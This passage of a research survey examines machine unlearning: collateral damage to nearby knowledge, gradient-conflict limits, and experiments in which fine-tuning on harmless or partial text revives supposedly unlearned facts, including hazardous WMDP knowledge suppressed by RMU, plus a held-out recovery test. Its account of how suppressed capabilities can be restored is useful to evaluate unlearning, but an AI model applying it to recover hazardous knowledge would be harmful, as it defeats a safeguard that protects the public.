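If every feature vector has length one, the inner product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A retained example with similarity 0.9 to the forgotten one has a factor of 0.9² = 0.81, and one with similarity 0.3 has a factor of 0.3² = 0.09. With η = 0.05, ten steps give c ≈ 2.5, so the two excess losses are about 2.1σ² and 0.23σ². After twenty steps they are about 27σ² and 3σ². Running the ascent for longer increases all the damage, but the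 ratio between the two losses stays at nine.

### Random labels, with and without repair

Another common way to make an image classifier forget is to train it on the examples it should forget, with random labels. Dolgova and Stich analysed this method in logistic regression. The model converts the logit, which is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩, into a probability that the example belongs to one of two classes. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 4 means 98%.

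Apart from weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the weights, this training also moves the weights only along the feature vectors of the forgotten examples. A retained example's logit therefore shifts according to how much of its own feature vector lies in the directions those vectors span. With one forgotten example and vectors of length one, the retained example's shift equals the forgotten example's shift multiplied by the similarity between their vectors.

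Suppose training on random labels lowers the forgotten example's logit from 4 to 0, and two retained examples also started at 4. The retained example with similarity 0.9 to the forgotten one loses 3.6, so its probability drops from 98% to 60%. The one with similarity 0.3 loses 1.2, and its probability drops only to 94%.

More training on random labels does not bring the model closer to the reference. With weight decay, all the logits drift towards 0, so the model ends up giving every label nearly the same probability, whatever the input.

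The usual repair is to fine-tune on the retain set during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich prove that if this fine-tuning covers the whole retain set and training runs to its limit with vanishingly small weight decay, the predictions on the retained training examples match those of the retrained model. Predictions on new examples may still differ if those examples share directions with the forgotten ones.

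Suppose a new example is half retained example x_r and half forgotten example x_f, and its logit is the average of theirs. The retrained model gives x_r a logit of 4. It was not trained on x_f, but gives it a logit of 2 because x_f resembles its training examples. The new example therefore gets 3. In the unlearned model, fine-tuning holds x_r at 4 while the random labels hold x_f at 0, so the new example gets only 2. It loses 1 because unlearning also removed what the retrained model generalises to x_f from the retained data. A developer who tested only the retained training examples would find no damage.

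### Digits and couches

In their first test, Dolgova and Stich had a network unlearn every 9 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling, and repeated each experiment ten times. With both methods, the closer a digit was to 9 in the network's representation, the more accuracy it lost relative to a network retrained without the 9s.

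They then used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and deleted half the training images of couches. This is harder than deleting a whole class, because a retrained network still learns about couches from the other half. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates in one calculation how the weights would have differed without the deleted data.

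| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Local teacher (described below) | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered the network's score by 1.3 points across all the retained images but by 33 points on the retained couches. It also left the network about equally good at the retained and the deleted couches, whereas the reference's scores on the two differ by 52 points. The method made the network worse at couches in general instead of undoing the contribution of particular photographs. Influence unlearning looks almost perfect on the retained images as a whole, but it lowered the score on the retained couches by 25 points.

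The random-label results fit the theory less well. Thorough fine-tuning should restore performance on the retained couches but not on new ones, yet here performance was 11 points below the reference on the retained couches and level with it on new ones. The training lasted only 20 epochs (passes through the data), which may be well short of the limit the theorem describes. The network also still recognised most of the deleted couches, which may have helped it recognise new ones.

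Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks. Across all six classes, gradient ascent left accuracy on the retained part of the class 28 to 43 points below the reference, while accuracy on all retained images fell by 1.3 to 4.4 points. The size of the drop within each class partly reflects how they chose the settings. They looked for settings that kept accuracy on the retained part of the class above 70%, and from those picked the one that caused the most forgetting. The concentration of the damage in one class is therefore better evidence for the theory than the exact size of the drop.

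After 90% of the couch images were deleted, influence unlearning scored 97.8% on all retained images but only 17.6% on the few retained couches, where the reference scored 98.8%. On new couches, the reference scored just 17.8%, so gradient ascent's score of 16.0% there, though low, reflects almost no collateral forgetting.

### Better targets for the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to training targets that don't match what a network retrained without the deleted data would predict. For a deleted example of a couch, the retrained network might still predict that it is probably a couch and possibly a bed, and random labels overwrite that prediction. The retrained network's prediction would be the ideal target, but getting it requires retraining.

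Their substitute is a small network, the local teacher. They find the 1,000 retained images whose activations are most similar to the average activation of the deleted images, and train the teacher on those 1,000 alone, with their true labels. The teacher then predicts class probabilities for the deleted images. They fine-tune the original network on the retained images with true labels and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

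The choice of neighbours is essential. The teacher that learned from neighbouring images classified 47.9% of the deleted couches correctly, almost the same as the retrained network's 47.4%. When the teacher learned from 1,000 random retained images instead, it classified only 0.3% correctly, and the final network's accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the reference.

When half of a class was in the forget set, the local teacher came closest to retraining on the overall measures for all six classes. With 90% of the couches in the forget set, it still beat the other methods on data near that set, but its accuracy on the retained couches was 75.6%, 23 points below retraining.

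### How much forgetting one update can get for free

These results describe particular methods, but Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, asked when every small change to the weights must do some harm. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and the retain set. A small change Δw raises each loss by roughly the inner product of that loss's gradient with Δw. The developer wants to raise the forget loss by at least Q without raising the retain loss, using a change of length at most R.

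The answer depends on the angle φ between the two gradients. At 90 degrees or more there is no conflict, because moving along g_f does not raise the retain loss. At smaller angles, the developer can meet both demands only if

Q ≤ R · ‖g_f‖ · sin φ

The product R · ‖g_f‖ is the most forgetting that a step of this length can achieve, and sin φ is the share of it that can be achieved without changing the retain loss. A step that leaves the retain loss unchanged can use only the part of g_f perpendicular to g_r, which has length ‖g_f‖ sin φ. The share is half when φ is 30 degrees, about 17% at 10 degrees, and zero when the gradients point in the same direction. If the developer demands more forgetting than that share allows, the update will increase the retain loss.

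Real networks can come close to the worst case, in which the forget and retain gradients point the same way. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.999 between these gradients in two image classifiers that had not yet grokked, or made the late jump in generalisation that some networks make long after fitting their training data. The angles are about 8 and 3 degrees, so only about 14% and 4% of the possible forgetting would have been achievable without harming performance on the retained data.

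Chen and colleagues tested how the conflict depends on the data. Using photographs in ten classes, they changed the forget set in stages from one whole class to a random sample of all classes. The inner product of the gradients rose with the degree of mixing, with a correlation of about 0.99. In a test with Llama-2-7B and a version of TOFU, adding paraphrases of the 400 forgotten items to the retain set raised the average inner product by about half.

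Their condition applies to a single update, assumes the loss is locally linear, and uses the average loss over the retain set. An update can satisfy it while performance worsens on near neighbours and improves on distant examples. The condition also compares the loss with that of the model just before the update, so a violation is not enough to show collateral forgetting in Dolgova and Stich's sense.

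### What the damage reveals about the mechanism

If unlearning damages neighbouring knowledge more than retraining does, the missing data can't explain the extra damage, because the retrained reference model also lacks that data and keeps the neighbouring knowledge. The unlearning method must have imposed something that retraining would not, such as a random label or an ever larger error. But the extra damage doesn't imply that the method removed the target knowledge, and two operations on the linear model above show why.

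The first is gradient ascent. Let A be the factor by which it has multiplied the error on x_f, about 2.6 after ten steps in the earlier example. The final prediction for x_f is then

A · (original prediction) − (A − 1) · (true answer)

If the true answer had been one unit higher, this prediction would be about 1.6 units lower. In the original model, any single answer had almost no effect on the prediction because the model was fitted to many examples. Gradient ascent has therefore made the forgotten answer easier to infer from the weights, as in the earlier example of the World Health Organization's founding date.

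The other operation removes the weights' entire component along x_f, so the prediction for x_f becomes zero whatever the true answer was. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, this removes almost every trace of that answer, because the answer affects the fitted weights almost entirely along x_f. The prediction for a neighbour changes by the old prediction for x_f multiplied by ⟨x_q, x_f⟩, so the excess loss again grows with the square of the similarity and is nine times as large for a neighbour at 0.9 as for one at 0.3.

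Gradient ascent keeps the information and this erasure destroys it, yet the damage follows the same curve in both cases.

In language models, too, damage to neighbouring knowledge could come either from losing that knowledge or from suppression triggered by related text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the second. When a harmless question happens to contain a token from the forget set, the unlearned model produces the scrambled activations meant for forbidden text and gives a worse answer. The paper compares the token to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave on a certain cue. Questions about neighbouring subjects contain more of these tokens, so this account also predicts that answers to those questions will be damaged most.

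One of Dolgova and Stich's control experiments shows how much information a network may hold that its outputs don't reveal. They trained another teacher on the original network's activations instead of the photographs, again using only retained neighbours. It recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, about twice as many as the ordinary teacher, because the original network had learned from those couches and its activations already reflected them. The result concerns the network before unlearning, so it does not show what gradient ascent left behind. But a method that changed only the final layer would leave those activations unchanged.

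The local teacher method does little damage, but this does not prove that it removes the knowledge. It trains the network to give the reference's answers, and the network could learn to do that while its weights still held the deleted data. The compression experiments discussed later test whether collateral damage can be reversed.

### From linear models to language models

The theorems treat an example's features as fixed, but unlearning in a neural network changes both the features and the weights that use them. The theorems cover gradient ascent and random labels, but not NPO or RMU. Dolgova and Stich ran one test on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, using photographs of house numbers. Gradient ascent caused no collateral damage in that test, but the model still recognised 100% of the digits it was meant to forget, so the test can't show whether forgetting them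 would have damaged other knowledge.

Xu and colleagues found greater damage near the forget set in language models, which they note fits Dolgova and Stich's analysis. They also tracked the retained examples' distances from the forget set while their own method unlearned facts about public figures. The distances changed by only 1.1% on average, and their ranking hardly changed. This makes the theory's assumption of fixed features less unrealistic than it seems, at least for that method. Such small changes would also be expected if unlearning had altered how the model uses its representations but left the representations largely intact, though distances are too coarse to show whether a particular fact survived.

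*GONE* (2026) found that, after unlearning, there was a 10% gap in answer probability between the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and those least similar. Neither *GONE* nor the work by Xu and colleagues measures the loss against a retrained model, so some of it could be a proper consequence of forgetting.

Similarity might also accompany damage for another reason, such as nearby facts being harder to begin with. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the cause more directly by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, with biology as the later forget set. They let biology articles update only a small reserved group of weights for a share of the training that ranged from none to all of it. The larger this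 share, the further apart the models' activations for biology and other subjects became.

They then unlearned biology in each model until its loss on biology had risen by 0.4, and compared the harm to other subjects. Under a weighted form of gradient ascent and under RMU, the harm was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the least separated one. Under a third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on the retain set, the harm was only 1.3 times as large in the least separated model as in the most separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the separation, but these comparisons are still much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation within one model.

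None of these experiments tests the squared relationship, and the damage in language models may not follow it. In Su and colleagues' multiple-choice test, for instance, damage outside the forget set varied little with distance.

Wybitul and colleagues also measured the harm to medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology. None of the methods had any data to protect these subjects. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much harm in the least separated model as in the most separated ones. For RMU they found no clear order among the six models, perhaps because its effects on these subjects were too small to tell apart. The geometric explanation therefore has its weakest support for RMU, the method that caused the losses in virology and jurisprudence.

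## Relearning from harmless text: does topic or sentence form matter?

An unlearned model fine-tuned on text that contains the forgotten answers may simply learn them again. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning unlearned models on related text without the answers.

In one of their tests, a small model, Phi-1.5, learned all the invented biographies in TOFU and then unlearned ten authors by gradient ascent. It was then fine-tuned on text that mentioned only one book by each of these authors, and asked for their other books. After light unlearning, fine-tuning revived missing titles in more than 70% of attempts. Heavier unlearning lowered this rate, and so did too much fine-tuning. In one run the success rate was 40% after 30 steps but only 20% after 60. By then the model had begun to make up titles that resembled the one in the training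 text.

Two more tests used the Harry Potter novels. In one, Llama-2-7B unlearned the series and was then fine-tuned on an excerpt from the books that did not mention Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before fine-tuning. It answered "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps and "Dolores Umbridge", another character, after 1,600.

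In the other test, Hu and colleagues had the model memorise eight paragraphs of one novel word for word, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on general facts that GPT-4 had written about the three main characters. Much of the original wording came back, especially after unlearning by gradient ascent or NPO. In one failed case, the model continued a sentence with words from a different part of the memorised passage, which it could hardly have done unless it still stored the passage.

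For hazardous knowledge, the fine-tuning text consisted of general passages based on public articles, with anything that answered a test question filtered out. GPT-4 graded the model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions, given without their multiple-choice options, from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.9 before unlearning. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the score to between 1.0 and 1.7, and fine-tuning raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2. Part of this rise may only be the return of readable English, because a model that writes gibberish gets the lowest grade whatever it knows.

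With RMU, the result depended on the type of test. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8% to 30.9% after unlearning and rose to 48.1% after fine-tuning, but the grade for written answers rose only from 1.9 to 2.2, and most of those answers repeated a single token. The model could pick out many of the right answers but couldn't write about them, so a developer who graded only its written answers would have thought that the unlearning had survived fine-tuning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that a handful of unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous capability that RMU had suppressed.

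### Which harmless text works best

Hu, Fu and colleagues attribute relearning to associations between tokens. Unlearning makes each token of the forgotten text less probable, but it doesn't necessarily break the link between one token and the next. They tested this on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the new text never contained "Mark". As "Anthony" became more probable again, "Mark" also became more likely to follow it. When the forgotten lists had contained seven copies of the pair, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of fine-tuning. With three copies the rate was 23%, and with one copy it was zero.

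English text ending in "Anthony" revived the pair every time, while lists of English women's names did so 20% of the time and gibberish 9% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, so the name alone was not enough.

They ran a similar comparison on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where gradient ascent had reduced accuracy to 24.7%. Relearning from related general knowledge raised accuracy to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German. Relearning from gibberish raised it only to 25.1%.

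These results suggest that fine-tuning text restores more of the forgotten material when its topic is closer to that material. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in a benchmark called BLUR, which supplies fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance. The least relevant text is always 20 paragraphs of *Lorem ipsum*, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler. They scored recovery as the share of the original model's answer that reappeared, in the same order, in the answer after fine-tuning, so a score of 1 means all of it reappeared. The table shows the results for gradient ascent.

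| Benchmark | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter trivia | 0.29 | 0.49 (passages about Harry Potter) | 0.35 (wizards and magic in general) | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 (general passages on related subjects) | 0.17 (college biology) | 0.15 |
| RWKU | 0.18 | 0.29 (films and celebrities) | 0.27 (car brands) | 0.16 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that recovery appears to increase with the text's relevance. The Harry Potter and WMDP results fit this well, but the RWKU results don't. The forgotten facts in RWKU are about famous people, and training on text about car brands recovered them almost as well as training on text about films and celebrities. With NPO, the car-brand text worked slightly better.

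They left TOFU out of this part of the benchmark because relevance is hard to grade when all the people are fictitious. But TOFU also gives experimenters the most control over what the model knew beforehand, and it became the main benchmark for testing the opposing view.

### Unequal amounts of training

In early 2026, Yoon and colleagues argued that BLUR had not compared the texts fairly, because it trained the model on each text for a fixed number of passes. A longer text takes more steps per pass, so the model's weights are updated more times. Some of the apparent advantage of relevant text could therefore come from extra training.

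The timing of the measurement also mattered, because recovery rises and falls during fine-tuning and a single measurement at the end misses earlier peaks. On WMDP, the high- and medium-relevance texts did receive the same number of steps, but the medium-relevance text had produced more recovery after two steps.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for every text, measured recovery after each step and reported the highest value. The advantage of relevant text largely disappeared. Medium-relevance text often did nearly as well as high-relevance text, and on the Harry Potter questions even *Lorem ipsum* gave similar recovery.

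This shows that BLUR's ranking is unreliable, but not that topic is irrelevant. Taking the highest value is a sensible way to test whether a text can ever revive the answers, but it gives full weight to a peak that occurs by chance. The score also measures shared wording rather than correctness, so a model could improve its score by returning to the original model's style.

### The same authors or the same question

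If topic doesn't explain the differences, something else must. Yoon and colleagues propose syntactic similarity, by which they mean similarity in the surface form of sentences. They measure it by counting the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) ÷ (length of the longer string)

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one change, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For two sets of sentences, Yoon and colleagues average the score over all pairs. Unrelated text still scores above zero because any two strings share some letters by chance. *Lorem ipsum* scores about 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, and the passages about Harry Potter score 0.19. Yoon and colleagues think these similar scores explain why the two revived the answers about equally well, though differences this small are weak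 evidence.

Their TOFU experiment sets topic and form against each other. A version of Llama-2-7B learned all 200 authors and then unlearned ten of them. The target was the authors' names. Each question gave a few details, such as an author's birthplace and date of birth, and asked for the full name. Yoon and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on one of two texts:

- other questions about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces or awards (similarity to the target 0.2349)
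- questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was meant to keep (similarity 0.4513)

They counted a success only if the complete name appeared in the answer. These are the success rates they report in one comparison:

| Fine-tuning steps | Other questions, same authors | Name questions, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
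| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The questions about the same authors contain the names that the model had unlearned. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. The model therefore saw both the name and the birthplace, but this didn't help it name the author born there. The questions about other authors contain none of the missing names, yet they revived most of them.

The same ordering appeared with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB pushes a model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. It suppressed the names fastest, but training on the name questions could restore them completely. Phi-1.5 also recovered names after training on the same form of question.

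However, the two texts differ in more than sentence form. The target questions and the name questions about other authors both give details and ask for a name, while the questions about the same authors usually give the name and ask for something else. The experiment therefore shows that practising the same kind of question matters, but it does not show whether this is due to the wording or the kind of fact requested.

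Yoon and colleagues ran two more tests on knowledge that models had acquired in pretraining. In the first, Llama-2-7B unlearned Harry Potter trivia. Training it on text about the same topic had little effect on its test score, even though the text directly or partly answered five of the ten questions. Training it on trivia in the same form about other fictional worlds, such as a question about Frodo Baggins's birthday, had a strong effect and sometimes raised the score above the original model's. Recovered knowledge alone can't explain these higher scores, so practice at answering trivia probably accounts for some of the gain.

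In the second test, Zephyr-7B unlearned the WMDP papers and was then asked about a passage in them on enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. One fine-tuning text kept the passage's sentences but replaced key terms with nonsense, so that "enzymes" became "caravans". The other copied the form of the test questions, also with nonsense content. After about 24 steps, the nonsense passage restored the score almost to its original level, while the nonsense questions had much less effect. Resemblance to the unlearned text evidently mattered more than resemblance to the test. But the nonsense passage still contained the enzyme's name and some scientific vocabulary, so some of the topic remained, and the test had only five questions.

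Hu, Fu and colleagues found that German text restored the WMDP answers almost as well as English text on the same subjects. This result is harder to explain by sentence form, because German text shares little wording with English papers. Topic seems to matter here, or at least something that translation preserves.

### How harmless text can act on forgotten answers

The gradients of the loss explain how text can make an answer more probable without containing it. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new text, and g_target the gradient on the forgotten questions and answers, both computed in the unlearned model. A fine-tuning step of size η on the new text changes the loss on the forgotten answers by roughly

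−η · ⟨g_new, g_target⟩

A small training step on harmless text lowers the loss on the forgotten answers if the gradients of the two losses have a positive inner product. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the step lowers the loss on the forgotten answers half as much as an equally long step on those answers themselves. Unlearning harms neighbouring text through the same kind of overlap, so later training on that text can also lower the loss on the forgotten answers.

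Yoon and colleagues found that name questions about other authors had gradients and last-token activations much more similar to the target's than other questions about the same authors did. But this overlap does not prove that the target names were still in the weights. Training on name questions would also teach a model that had never learned those names to begin an answer with "The full name of the author is", which would lower its average loss on the target questions without teaching it any of the target names.

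Yoon and colleagues therefore separated each answer into a template, the phrasing that many answers share, and a keyword, the name. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. They attribute this to the rigid form of the data, in which the questions all begin alike and so do the answers, so that much of the unlearning acts on the repeated phrasing.

They tested this by giving the unlearned model the opening of the answer, up to the name. The opening only repeated details from the question, but the model completed it with the right name in about 90% of cases, far more often than when it had to start the answer itself. This is some of their best evidence of suppression because it involves no fine-tuning. The model could still produce the names and had mainly lost the phrase that led to them.

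Form need not always be the trigger for relearning, as a different kind of system shows. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each entity and each type of relation as a list of numbers and use these lists to score possible facts. To forget a fact, an unlearning method changes the numbers for the entities in it, which also makes true facts about those entities score worse. Later training on those true facts moves the numbers back, and the forgotten fact returns too. In their experiments, the recovery came mainly through shared entities and hardly at all through shared types of relation.

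This result and the TOFU result both fit a simpler rule, that relearning happens when new training reverses the particular changes unlearning made. The two results seem opposed because shared entities are like a shared topic, while shared relations are more like a shared form of question. But on TOFU, unlearning largely affected a form of answer, and in the graph it affected the entities. *Lorem ipsum*, German biology and questions about other authors may all cause relearning to the extent that their gradients overlap with the changes unlearning made.

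*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for the effect of topic. Related text may push the model more strongly towards responses that contain the knowledge than towards responses that don't, even if the text contains none of it. The theory applies only to knowledge a model acquired in fine-tuning, so it covers TOFU but not WMDP.

### Paraphrasing before unlearning

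If unlearning mainly affects repeated phrasing, varying the phrasing should make it affect the names more. Yoon and colleagues vary it with a method they call syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite each name question in several ways, discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar, and used the rest for unlearning. For example, a direct request for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain day might become a remark that a well-known writer was born there that day, followed by a casual question about who it was.

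The average similarity between the name questions about other authors and the questions in the forget set fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, fine-tuning on the name questions revived none of the forgotten names. The losses on the template and the name now rose about equally. Supplying the opening of the answer still produced the right name in 30% of cases after 25 steps of unlearning, but in none after that.

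Paraphrasing also reduced the collateral damage. The table gives the average of three measures, each scored from 0 to 1. They cover the wording of the answers, the probability of the right answer, and how that probability compares with those of wrong answers.

| Knowledge to keep | Unlearned on the original questions | Unlearned on paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
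| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Other invented authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to faster forgetting, which requires fewer steps and so does less damage. The improvement was largest for questions about the invented authors, which also look most like the target. Even so, after unlearning on paraphrased questions, the model gave correct answers about these authors an average probability of only 0.06. Paraphrasing eased the trade-off between forgetting and usefulness but did not eliminate it. Llama-3-8B's paraphrases worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, so the remedy does not depend on an expensive model.

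However, the relearning test is biased towards the remedy, because Yoon and colleagues varied the form of the unlearning questions but left the fine-tuning questions in the original form, so the two no longer matched. If relearning depends on matching form, as they argue, a harder test would be to fine-tune on questions about other authors written in the same varied forms as the new forget set. The supplied openings failed to elicit the names, which is better evidence that the names became less accessible, though it can't show that they were removed from the weights.

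### Where the revived names came from

If an unlearned model again produces a name that the new text never contained, the name must come from the weights or from guessing. Yoon and colleagues rule out guessing by fine-tuning the retrained reference model for TOFU on the same two texts. It produced none of the target names, even after 47 steps. A model cannot easily guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthplace and a date, and the scoring gave no credit for part of a name.

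Hu, Fu and colleagues also checked for guessing on TOFU, but their control was weaker than the reference Yoon and colleagues used. They fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on the relearning text alone, and it produced none of the missing titles. However, that model had not learned the other 190 authors either, so it was less familiar than the unlearned model with the patterns in TOFU's invented biographies.

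In their test of text memorised word for word, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-2-7B on general facts about Harry Potter. It reproduced the novel no better afterwards (a score of 0.141, against 0.145 before), so it evidently did not learn the passage from those facts.

The case for suppression is therefore strong for these names, titles and passages. The weights still carried the information after unlearning, and fine-tuning made the model output it again. It remains unclear whether the names that did not return were removed or suppressed.

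If the form of the question triggers relearning, the unlearning probably blocked a pattern of answering, and that block should also fail when someone asks for the same fact in another way. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found such failures in tests on facts about famous people. Training a model to refuse direct questions lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences, and only 5% for multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on ordinary prose lowered it by 49% for fill-in-the-blank sentences but by 20% for multiple choice, where the answer is a letter that the unlearning had never suppressed.

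A block can also stop a model from using knowledge that nobody wanted it to forget. In another part of BLUR, Hu, Kale and colleagues took general-knowledge questions from MMLU and replaced a wrong option with a term from the WMDP forget set. An algebra question might then have a biology term among its numerical options. The change should make the question easier, if anything, because the new option is obviously wrong. Yet the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU dropped from 61% to 50%, while models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB hardly changed. The RMU model answered more of the same questions correctly before the change, so RMU can't have removed the knowledge behind those lost answers. At least some of RMU's collateral damage is therefore suppression triggered by forget-set terms.

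Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with training a model to refuse, which is meant only to suppress knowledge. On TOFU, the models trained to refuse recovered nearly all the names within a few steps of fine-tuning on similar questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer. Unlearning may have erased some of the names, or it may only have moved the weights further from values at which the model answers.

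Changing more weights during unlearning does not necessarily give more protection against relearning. When Yoon and colleagues unlearned names by adjusting all the weights, fine-tuning a small set of added weights brought the names back faster than fine-tuning the whole model. But they used a learning rate 50 times as high for the added weights, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning the smaller set is inherently better at undoing unlearning.

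Guessing is much harder to rule out for hazardous knowledge, because WMDP has no retrained reference model. General biology passages may help a model work out an answer it never knew, even if they don't state it. Fazel and colleagues found that a model retrained without the forgotten facts could partly infer them from the remaining facts in their graphs, so they counted only recovery beyond that model's. Without a retrained model, the test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, as in Deeb and Roger's test.

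## Testing whether held-out facts come back

Deeb and Roger point out that the speed at which an unlearned model relearns forgotten facts means little without a baseline. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provided one by comparing a model unlearned with RMU to a model whose developers had filtered the unwanted material out of the training data. Both then trained on an equal mix of forget and retain text until they predicted the unwanted material as well as an unfiltered model did. The RMU model took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of forget text, while the filtered model took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, which suggests that RMU had left much of the knowledge in place. Most developers have no filtered model to compare with, however, and any who did could use it instead of unlearning.

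Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem by measuring whether training on some of the forgotten facts brings back others that are not in the training text.

### Retraining on one part and testing on the other

The test needs a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another. Deeb and Roger randomly split the set into T and V and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T, which represents the facts an attacker already has, and measure its accuracy on V. Because T carries no information about V, a model that answers questions about V well afterward must have kept the answers in its weights through unlearning.

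Retraining on T, one part of the unlearned facts, can revive V, the held-out part, because unlearning treated both alike. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to avoid the right answers to questions about these facts, training on the right answers for T should weaken that tendency for V too. If it erased the facts in V, the model can't recover them from T, which contains no information about them.

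Write θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning method. The developer wants the U that minimises

max over attacks of the average accuracy on V of Attack(U(θ), T)

with the average taken over random splits into T and V. An experiment can try only some attacks, so its result is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with four datasets:

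| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Questions from groups of subjects with little in common | Pretraining | Other groups of MMLU subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | A filtered set of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Educational web text |
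| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning | Some groups of MMLU subjects |

To keep the facts in WMDP independent, Deeb and Roger dropped questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, and questions that closely resemble one another. Only 785 of the 3,260 questions remained. In each dataset, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

The experiments covered gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on false statements. For example, if the fact is that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, the model trains on sentences giving 1971, 1973 and 1978. All three methods used plain sentences for unlearning, while the retraining and the final test used four-choice questions, so a method had to suppress the facts in a format it had not trained on.

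For each unlearned model, they tried six learning rates, checked accuracy on V after each of six passes through T, and kept the best result, averaged over two choices of V. Choosing the best result on V makes recovery look slightly higher than it is. With so few test questions, the margin of error is up to 5.5 points.

### How to read a recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

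recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The original model also retrains on T because practice with the questions may improve any model's score. If it then gets 60% of V right and the unlearned model gets 54%, the recovery rate is 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90.

Even if unlearning had removed every fact, the model would still guess 25% of the answers correctly, and the recovery rate would be 25 ÷ 60 = 0.42. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores gives (54 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25) = 0.83, which is the better estimate of how much knowledge came back.

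The lowest possible recovery rate also depends on the original model's score. If the original model scored 95%, complete removal would give a rate of about 0.26 instead of 0.42, so the same rate can mean different things on different datasets.

### Facts learned in pretraining

Deeb and Roger first set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to keep fell by no more than 5% of its original value. Every method then had a recovery rate of at least 88% on all three datasets of pretrained facts. In the example above, a rate of 88% would become 79% after correcting for guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

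The 5% limit might have held the methods back, since protecting other knowledge restricts how much the weights can change. Deeb and Roger therefore made RMU progressively stronger on the Years dataset, until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep had dropped to 25%, the level of guessing. Accuracy on V after retraining remained high. Even with no retain term, retraining often brought the facts back.

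This is some of the clearest evidence that unlearning can cause collateral damage without removing the target knowledge. RMU ruined the model's performance on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, but the target dates were still in the weights.

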